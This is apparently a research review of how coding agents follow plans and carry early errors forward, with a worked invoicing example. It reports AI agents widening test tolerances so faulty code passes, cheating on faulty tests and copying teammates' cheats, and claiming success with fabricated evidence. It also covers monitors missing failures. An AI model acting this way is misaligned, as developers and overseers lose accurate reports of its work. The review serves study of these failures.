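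Other results from Atlassian suggest that a fair number did. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue accurately, although some of the rest were neutral. All of them had reached the coding stage at least once, so each had approved at least one plan. In a separate test on 369 completed Atlassian issues, HULA working without human help picked exactly the right files for 15%, compared with 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Engineers eventually merged HULA's code for 56 issues, or 13% of those with approved plans. The merge rate is weaker evidence about planning than the other two results, because a good plan can still lead to bad code, which models often wrote in 2024.

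### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 crowd workers an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and mostly they did. Depending on the task and the experimental group, 75% to 97% judged the sound plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly. Trust was almost unrelated to plan quality, with a correlation of 0.056.

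The clearest example is a currency task in which the user wanted two exchanges and the plan put both in a single step. The agent missed one of them because it could carry out only one action per step, a limit that a tutorial had explained to participants. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89% and 80% of participants trusted it, but it failed every time.

The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. One was for a credit card payment, which the agent got right 78% of the time when it carried out the plan unaided, yet He and colleagues counted participants who trusted that plan as wrong. A reader can also judge a plan correctly and still be wrong about the result. Most participants trusted a travel plan that was sound, but the unaided agent chose an unsuitable itinerary so often that only 6% of the trips came out right.

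About half of the participants could edit the plans. On a five-point scale, their edits raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other. The edits also lowered all three sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and didn't make people's trust more accurate. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", then realised that a couple had needed another look.

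The participants were members of the public working with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Professional developers would surely notice more in plans for their own code. Agents also now write much better plans, so fewer are flawed, but those that are may be harder to spot because they read as smoothly as the good ones.

### Why developers rely on the plan

Experienced developers also take plans on trust, although they have better reasons. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work. Before a task, developers set limits on the agent and write standing instructions. They then plan with it, sometimes by questioning a draft, splitting up the job or writing the most important piece of code themselves. While the agent works, they can watch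 its actions and reasoning, but most interviewees rarely did. Afterwards, they review the result.

That final review was hard work because there was a lot of code and the developers hadn't written it, so they took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well, including one who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had known for less than a month.

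Another shortcut was to treat the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite five of the 17 for this. One said that he just looks at the plan and doesn't care what the agent does in between. Another, who had found it too slow to follow and criticise every step, now settles the requirements, technical specification and task list in advance so that the model can "blindly follow" them.

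Agents often depart from their plans, so a developer may get code that differs from the plan they approved. If the agent does follow the plan, it builds any false premise in the plan into the code. Comparing the code with the plan won't reveal the error, because the two match.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The 17 were frequent users at well-funded companies, and for production software they usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less. The interviews are good evidence that some skilled developers rely on plans in this way, and of why they do, but not of how common the habit is or how often it lets a mistake through. The risk is probably greater in longer runs, where more work depends on each plan. The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping. They settled on the second view, that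 these are "not lazy shortcuts" but necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much for anyone to check.

Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, half had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed through the review. One would read at most a page before accepting. Another said the agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Ten people from the researchers' own professional networks are too few to estimate a rate, but they described the same kind of routine approval at several companies.

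### Marking the guesses

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for a popular code editor, to make the guesses in a plan easier to find. The agent must tag each important assumption as something it saw in the code, a claim from a named outside source, something it will test later, or a bare assertion. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a test or say what happens if the assumption is false. The agent also lists what it inspected and what it couldn't reach, which might have prompted someone to ask about the other team's wiki.

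For each major design decision, the agent gives its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. Every phase of the plan ends with acceptance checks. Some are commands with an expected result, and others are questions that only a person can answer, such as whether a layout looks right. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on any passage or add a check, then send the plan back for revision. An assumption stands unless the developer rejects it. The researchers chose this default because they expected people to click through a long series of mandatory confirmations without reading them.

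In the invoicing plan, a tagged assumption might read, "Floating-point amounts round correctly to the cent. Asserted, not checked. If false, some bills will be off by a cent." The developer could then add a check that a charge of 1.005 rounds to 1.01, which would fail the first time the agent ran it. But the agent does the tagging, so an assumption it overlooks gets no tag. Waypoint instructs the agent to reread the finished plan for unstated premises. This presumably helps, but the same model has to find what it missed the first time.

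To test Waypoint, Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. The features were a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and manual ordering within lists. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the agent's built-in plan mode for the other, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing. Half worked with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, and half with Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further human help.

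Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the built-in mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The researchers sorted everything the participants asked for or commented on:

| Subject of the request or comment | Waypoint | Built-in plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
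| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent should work | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular part | 8 | 0 |

With Waypoint, participants asked for tests or evidence more than three times as often, and corrected the software's intended behaviour about twice as often. They spent less effort making the plan readable. However, they were no more likely to challenge how the agent meant to build the feature, which would include choices like storing money as floating-point numbers. Some of the extra requests for clarification may have been about such choices. In seven of the 32 sessions, the participant asked for nothing.

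Participants reported more control with Waypoint (4.13 out of 5, against 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 against 3.38). Although 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, their scores on a comprehension quiz showed no significant difference. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the codebase and not the plan, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. If Waypoint raised confidence without raising understanding, it would make bad approvals more likely.

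The researchers also traced participants' requests from the accepted plans into the code. Agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the built-in mode. Six of the seven requests missed in the built-in mode were about tests, final checks or working in small increments. For example, one participant had the agent add a final step to compare the finished work with every requirement in the ticket, but the agent never did it. During implementation, Waypoint also instructs the agent to work through the acceptance checks and record the evidence. Those instructions may explain the better follow-through more than the review does.

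All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, and so did 16 others that agents wrote without a plan. The tests didn't cover the user interface, and one implementation passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. The test results therefore don't show whether the longer reviews led to better software. It is encouraging that developers asked for more evidence with Waypoint, but the researchers didn't plant any false premises in the plans, so it is unknown whether developers would catch more of them.

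### Checking the code instead

Many developers would say that a plan isn't worth an extra ten minutes. One practitioner Felder and colleagues interviewed spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. The code is better evidence than the plan in one respect, because it is what the agent did. If the developer doesn't like the code, they can throw it away and start again.

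For small jobs this seems right. Another practitioner skipped a section of a plan and lost 30 minutes during deployment as a result. If careful review takes ten minutes per plan, it has to prevent a loss of that size in about one plan in three to save as much time as it takes. Waypoint's implementation stage also took almost seven minutes longer per plan and cost 86 cents more. Its users seemed to make a similar trade-off. Fourteen of the 16 said it made them more confident about large or risky changes, but one would switch to the built-in mode for a small bug fix.

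Skimming either the plan or the code is reasonable if someone studies the other, but skimming both is dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, only 56% said they inspect changes line by line or file by file when reviewing an agent's code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". A team can skim both without anyone being careless, if one person approves the plan expecting a colleague to read the code and the colleague assumes that the plan settled the design.

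Even a careful reader of the code may miss a bad premise. For example, a column that stores money as floating-point numbers looks normal, especially to the developer who approved it an hour earlier.

Starting again also gets harder once the software is in use. The developer can discard the invoicing service before it goes live and lose an afternoon's work, but once it has sent out a month of bills, restoring the old code won't correct the amounts that customers have already paid. A developer with five minutes to review a plan would do well to spend most of them on how it stores data and what it sends to other people.

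## How a plan carries an accepted error into later steps

Suppose the developer approves the invoicing plan, which stores money as floating-point numbers. The agent then builds the database schema, the interface, the discount calculation, the totals, the tests and a monthly report, in that order. Each step builds on earlier ones, and most steps look correct.

### The invoicing service in six steps

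The plan lists an amount column of type `double`, which usually means a binary floating-point number, so the agent creates that column in the schema. The agent then saves a charge of $19.99 and reads back 19.99, so the column seems to work.

Next the agent writes the interface, the functions that other programs call to add charges and fetch bills. It checks the schema to see how the database stores money and gives those functions floating-point parameters to match. Nothing needs converting, and a decimal type, though correct, would now look like a mistake because it wouldn't match the schema.

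The discount calculation takes a floating-point price from the interface, multiplies it and rounds the result to the cent. With 10% off, it correctly turns $20.00 into $18.00 and $19.99 into $17.99. But 10% off $1.15 is $1.035, which the developer's rule rounds up to $1.04, and `round(1.15 * 0.9, 2)` gives 1.03. At this discount, only prices that end in 5 give an exact half cent, and some of those still round correctly, so the agent could try a dozen prices without seeing the problem.

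The totals step adds up the discounted charges. A tax-exempt customer who buys something for $50.00 along with the discounted $1.15 item gets a bill for $51.03. Checking the bill by adding up its lines also gives $51.03, because the discounted item's line is already a cent short.

The agent now writes tests for the totals. It works out from the requirements that this bill should come to $51.04 and writes a test for exactly that amount, which fails. This failure is the best chance in the run to find the error. But the agent follows well-known advice that seems to fit, which is not to test floating-point numbers for exact equality because tiny discrepancies make equal amounts look different (0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004). It changes the test to allow a difference of up to one cent. The bill for $51.03 then passes, and so does the rest of the suite.

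The advice is sound, but the tolerance is far too wide. On a bill of this size, harmless floating-point discrepancies are much smaller than a millionth of a cent, so a tolerance of a thousandth of a cent would have allowed them and still caught the missing cent. But an agent that has already accepted storing money as floating-point numbers can easily mistake a one-cent gap for another harmless discrepancy.

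The monthly report adds up the stored totals, so it agrees with the bills exactly. The tests allow an error of one cent per bill, so at 100,000 bills a month the report could be wrong by up to $1,000 without any bill exceeding that tolerance. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because most bills contain no exact half cents. But these errors always lower the total, so they accumulate instead of cancelling out.

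The written plan specified the column type, and the conversation still contained the developer's suggestion and the agent's agreement. The code passed the choice from the schema to the interface and beyond, and the tests then made it look verified. In a longer run, a summary of the conversation or a handoff to another agent could also have carried the error forward.

### How closely agents follow a plan

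Liu and colleagues measured the influence of the plan itself by running SWE-agent, an open-source harness, with eight plan settings. One setting used the standard four-phase plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), and another used no plan. Two dropped a phase, two added phases, one moved patching before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

Their compliance score combines three fractions. Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share that it carried out in the planned sequence, judged by when each phase first appeared. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent did things outside the plan. The score is the geometric mean:

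PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent read the code, patched it and stopped without running a test, and the patch didn't fix the bug. The agent carried out two of the four phases in the right sequence, so coverage and order were both 0.5, and it did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity was 1. It still scored (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The standard plan helped GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small only slightly, and both followed much of the same routine without it. It helped the two DeepSeek models more. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. This fits the idea that an early instruction loses influence as the prompt fills with file contents and error messages.

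The finding that a poor plan does worse than none needs qualification. Dropping the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini badly, as one would expect. But DeepSeek-R1 sent malformed tool calls on 349 tasks when the plan lacked a reproduction phase, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. A closing summary hardly makes a plan bad, so this model's failures are weak evidence about the effect of plan quality. DeepSeek-V3 solved slightly more tasks with the reordered plan (196 against 191), though that could be chance.

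The phases in these plans were missing, added or out of order. None of the plans contained a wrong technical claim, such as "floating-point amounts round correctly". The study therefore shows that a plan's structure affects later steps, but it does not measure how often an agent would carry out a mistaken instruction or notice the mistake. Reminders might even make matters worse in the invoicing example, because they would repeat the plan's mistaken column type.

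Departing from a plan can also stop an error. Liu and colleagues found some tasks that agents solved only without a plan. With the standard plan, the agent wrote an incorrect test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have remembered the fix from training. An agent on the invoicing job could likewise ignore the plan and choose a decimal column, but it could also skip the one planned check that would have exposed the rounding error.

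*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a wrong technical claim, using projects whose standing instructions no longer matched the code. When the two conflicted, Claude Code followed the code in only 7.5% of its choices and Codex in 0.8%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the instructions, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code to 94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex.

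This is good evidence that agents will build on false written guidance. However, an agent may reasonably take such a file as a statement of what the developer wants. The remedy also depends on the code being right. In the invoicing service, the plan and the code agree, so an agent that trusts the code over the plan will still use floating-point numbers.

### Errors in the code and in the agent's reasoning

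An error can remain in code long after the plan is gone. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Nobody told the agents whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after a successful stage, but only 22.6% of the time after a failed one.

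Difficult features could explain some of this gap, so the researchers also compared agents at the same stage of the same feature. The rates were then 72.6% and 29.0%. Some of the remaining gap could arise because weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages, but the trajectories also support a direct effect. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages and fully explained 47.1%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so the main difficulty seems to be detection.

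These results concern how a defect in the code affects the next stage. The defects were not planted suggestions, and the tests measured wrong behaviour, not the structural decay that can also build up over successive specifications. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which traces similar chains of errors, reports that buggy code frequently stops later tests from running at all. Some inherited errors are therefore easy to notice, but a floating-point column is harder to spot because it doesn't stop the tests from running.

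Wrong beliefs in the conversation are often less harmful. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro. The average run contained 191 checkable claims about the task, and at least 9.6% of all claims were wrong. Yet 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one wrong claim. Sometimes the agent corrected itself, as when its own check disproved a belief about how a library compares version numbers. In other cases, the patch didn't depend on the wrong claim.

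In failed runs, only about one wrong claim in 26 led directly to a defect in the patch, but 127 of the 188 incorrect patches traced back to at least one such claim. In one task, the agent had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users. It considered whether tags were case-sensitive and concluded "Probably exact". The forum software converts tags to lower case before saving them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

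The researchers then replayed the failed runs and corrected these claims just before the agent submitted its patch. The agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, typically by changing about 13 lines. The researchers take this as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because a correction also draws the agent's attention to the faulty code.

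The number of wrong beliefs in a run therefore matters less than how much code depends on them. In the invoicing service, almost everything that handles money depends on the column type. The timing of the agent's acceptance matters for the same reason, as the early agreement in XYEval's failed runs suggested.

### Tests that agree with faulty code

The tests in the invoicing service should have been an independent check, but the agent wrote them after the code and in the same conversation. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect of this order on small programming tasks. Tests written by five models caught about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained a faulty program, and 25% when the models wrote them in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description.

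Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference, so wrong expected answers probably caused it. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers selected hard-to-detect faults. A new conversation helps only if the description is right. If the developer writes in the request that floating-point money is accurate to the cent, the new conversation starts with the same false premise.

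A test cannot catch the rounding error if the agent calculates the expected bill with the same faulty function. Both figures are then a cent short, so the exact-equality test passes. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes four ways code can influence the test that checks it, including through the expected value and the width of the tolerance.

Agents sometimes weaken a test that has exposed a problem. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing projects. In 75 of them (11.1%), it kept tests with faulty expectations. Some preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, and others had become too weak to check the intended property. Even so, the agents' test suites caught more deliberately planted bugs, on average, than human-written ones.

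A bad premise probably survives testing more often because the tests miss it than because the agent loosens a tolerance. A typical suite for the invoicing service might use prices like $20.00 and pass at the first attempt. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the agent changed correct code to fit a bad test, or discarded a good test to suit bad code, in less than 10% of failures. Most of the failed programs passed the agent's own tests, which didn't capture everything the task required. Deliberate shortcuts also look rare. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the 14 agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut, although each had only 12 chances.

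Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, reran bug-fixing agents' checks on the original, unfixed code. A check that passes there too can't show that the bug is gone. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46.0% provided no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug.

FeatureArc reports a similar result. Stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. Among these stages, the rate was 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. A passing test suite is therefore least informative when the agent is already building on an error.

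### Summaries and handoffs

When the harness compacts a long conversation, the agent continues from a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports on 44 real coding sessions in which developers had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept about 81%. Instructions about how to work or what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the invoicing service, the summary would probably keep the mistaken instruction "store amounts as floating-point numbers", because it describes the product, and would be more likely to lose "check the rounding before you finish".

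A summary can also make a suggestion look like an established fact. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic prompt for writing these summaries. The prompt asks for the state of the work, next steps and anything learned, but not for a record of which claims the agent has tested. "The developer suggested floating point and I agreed" could easily become "amounts use floating point". According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Claude Code's harness tells the agent that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript, which is useful if the agent already has doubts.

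Handoffs between agents create similar problems. *AECP* (2026) takes three causes of failed coordination from an earlier benchmark, CooperBench. In one, an agent promises a change but doesn't make it, and its partner proceeds as if it had. For example, the agent that builds the totals might promise to correct the rounding later, and the agent that writes the monthly report might assume the stored totals are already correct.

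*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating passes between agents. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so passing the faulty test counted as cheating. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

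GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that included one.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted".

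The effect also lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the habit. They might pass on a technical premise much better. A handoff note for the invoicing service would very likely include the column type, because the next agent needs to know it.

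With an honest mistake, as with these cheats, a later agent finds code that appears to work, sometimes with a mark of approval, and uses it as a model. But Vaid's agents had a strong reason to copy, since no correct program could pass every visible test. An agent has no comparable reason to store money as floating-point numbers, because a decimal column would pass the invoicing tests just as well. However, Vaid's agents had to break an explicit rule to copy the cheat, while an agent that copies a floating-point column breaks no rule that it can see, so it has less reason to hesitate.

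## When early errors become irreversible and when they show

In the invoicing service, no test failed until four steps after the agent chose the wrong column type, and by then a repair would have taken much more work. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured delays like this in real runs.

The researchers studied Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, all from 2025, in three harnesses. To compare the 21 combinations of model and harness fairly, they kept only the 89 tasks that every combination had attempted. This left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for what went wrong in each failed run and when. Two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels.

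### Error, lock-in and first sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in a failed run. The decisive error is the one that, looking back over the whole run, determined its failure. It need not be the agent's first error. Lock-in is the step after which the agent never made a correct recovery. The first sign is the earliest visible evidence of trouble, such as an error message or a failed check. These marks give two intervals:

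fix window = lock-in − decisive error

observability lag = first sign − lock-in

The lag is negative if a warning appears before lock-in.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. A successful `cd` also prints nothing, so the agent assumed it was in the repository. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, and it went on to write every page of the site there. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to stage its work, and git reported that the directory was not a git repository. The fix window was 6 − 2 = 4 steps, and the observability lag was 23 − 6 = 17 steps.

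This failure wasn't completely silent. At step 6 the agent told git to create a branch and got no output. Git normally prints a message whether that command succeeds or fails, so an attentive reader might have become suspicious. The agent could still have fixed the mistake at step 23 by moving the finished pages to the right place. The error counts as locked in only because the agent didn't do this. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable when they saw no recovery, even if one might have been possible.

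### Why the typical fix window is one step

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half had made their decisive error by step 7. The median lock-in, the point where the error became irreversible, came at about step 12. Among failed runs that showed any visible sign of trouble, the median first sign came at about step 16.

The median window for fixing a decisive error was only one step, even though the median error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. This is possible because the median gap can differ from the gap between the medians. For example, suppose three runs make their decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 14 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 15. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the windows are 9, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1.

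The real windows were just as uneven. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, leaving no window. The window was at least three steps long in 44% of runs and more than ten in 239 runs (one in five). A developer who checks on the agent every ten steps would be too late for most of these errors but in time for a sizeable minority.

Zhao and colleagues also say that signs of failure emerge around ten steps after the decisive error. This figure too is the difference between two medians, and the median for signs of failure leaves out runs that never showed any, so it's a poor guide to the delay in any one run.

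### What the errors were

The most common cause of a decisive error, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused another 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues group these two causes with misread output, ignored warnings and premature action as epistemic errors, in which the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, and misused it. Epistemic errors caused 57.9% of the failures, missing knowledge or skill caused 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

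In one example, the agent had to create a shared directory, `/srv/shared`. It ran two commands joined with `&&`, which runs the second only if the first succeeds. The first was to create the directory, and the second was to add a user group with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights. The error "sudo: not found" was therefore evidence that the directory already existed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory and eventually built it somewhere else.

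The agents came up with these premises themselves, since Terminal-Bench gives them a written task and no developer who proposes a cause or a design. The study covers what happens after an agent adopts a false belief, but the 30.7% doesn't estimate how many failures begin with an accepted bad suggestion. A false belief that came from a developer might well last longer, because the developer's words stay in the prompt and appear to confirm it.

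A task description can also mislead an agent without containing anything false. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, includes a report about ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The report accurately describes trouble during the election of a lead server. In several runs, the agent treated this symptom as a guide to the bug's location and began by searching the code that handles elections and synchronisation. The faulty lines were in the function that shuts a server down.

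The share of failures that researchers blame on bad assumptions depends a good deal on the setting and on what they count. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals requirements over a long coding session. A language model labelled 287 failed runs, and only about 14% of the labels were misinterpretations or bad assumptions. Forgotten requirements and technical bugs each made up about a third. Requirements that arrive over many turns are presumably easier to forget than a single written task. The labels also describe what was wrong at the end of a run, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked for what triggered the failure. The two can differ because a false premise can easily lead to a technical bug.

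### What agents did after an error

Zhao and colleagues found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Recovery took a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). However, 92% of successful runs responded to a signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% and 37% figures presumably refer only to runs that received a signal.

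Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A successful run never locks in, so a response counts whenever it happens. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and lock-in often came within a step or two of the decisive error. The errors may also have differed in difficulty, because an error that the agent recovers from can't have been decisive. The figures are consistent with agents failing because they ignore warnings, but also with some errors being harder to fix.

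*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents ignore warnings. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on web research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. The chat software had displayed both mistakes on screen.

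Most agents in Zhao and colleagues' study kept working after lock-in. The researchers sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did from then on, and calculated how much of the wasted work each behaviour accounted for:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
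| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents wasted the most steps when they repaired the wrong problem. They knew something was wrong but had misdiagnosed it, so each repair looked sensible but didn't help. A developer who suggests a wrong cause could easily lead an agent to make the same mistake, although the study didn't test that.

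Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, including runs where fabrication wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was mostly a response to failure rather than its cause. A developer who reads only the agent's last message would think such a run had succeeded.

### Why a monitor caught so little

Labels written after a run ends can't help while it is still going, so Zhao and colleagues asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge from a run's opening steps whether it had already passed lock-in. They used 600 runs, half of which had failed, and cut them at various points to produce 2,659 excerpts.

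When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in cases when given just the task name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Adding the requirements raised the share caught from 15% to 32% for false premises and from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements. A monitor clearly needs a description of what the agent is supposed to achieve, but even with one, it missed most failures.

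The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it lacks foresight. That is probably true, but this figure is weak evidence for it, because the monitor was asked whether lock-in had already happened. A perfect monitor would have answered no every time before lock-in and scored zero. Asking whether the agent was relying on an unchecked assumption would have been a fairer test of early warning.

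Other researchers have tried to predict from the early part of a run whether it will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show why high scores for such predictors can mislead. An agent solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses no information from the run and rates every attempt at the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Within either task, the same predictor's AUROC is 0.50, no better than a coin toss.

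When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task, predictors scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run and improved later. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 147,002 runs, with a trained monitor scoring 0.50 within tasks after 20,000 tokens of text. By that point, agents in the largest set of runs had usually run a test, and a third had edited code.

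These predictors were mostly simple statistical models or small language models, so a stronger model might do better. It would still face the problem in the `cd` example, where the run looked normal long after it had gone wrong.

### Do the labels mark the right step?

The people who labelled these runs knew how each one had ended, and hindsight can make an ordinary step look fatal. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested hindsight labels by experiment. They took failed SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from April 2026. For various steps in each run, they restored the files and conversation exactly as they had been and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The damage done by a step is then:

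drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a run on Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. The agent succeeded in nine of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

Four OpenAI models then read 47 of the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Only seven of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator also marked steps in some of the runs, and the chance of success did not drop at five of the ten that the researchers tested.

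This makes the near-perfect agreement on timing between Zhao and colleagues' two annotators less reassuring, though it doesn't directly refute their labels, because a first mistake need not be the decisive one. Both annotators had seen the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have pulled them towards the same step. The draft may not have been very good, either. In Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the same model found the exact first mistake in only 25% of failed Terminal-Bench runs. When Shen and colleagues had a person and Claude Opus 5.5 label runs without a shared draft, the two agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs.

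Many failures may have no decisive step. In 30 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in all 1,184 of their failed runs, so some of those marks probably pick out one point in a gradual decline. Their agents also passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the combination. If a model's chance of solving a task is near zero from the start, no later step can lower it much.

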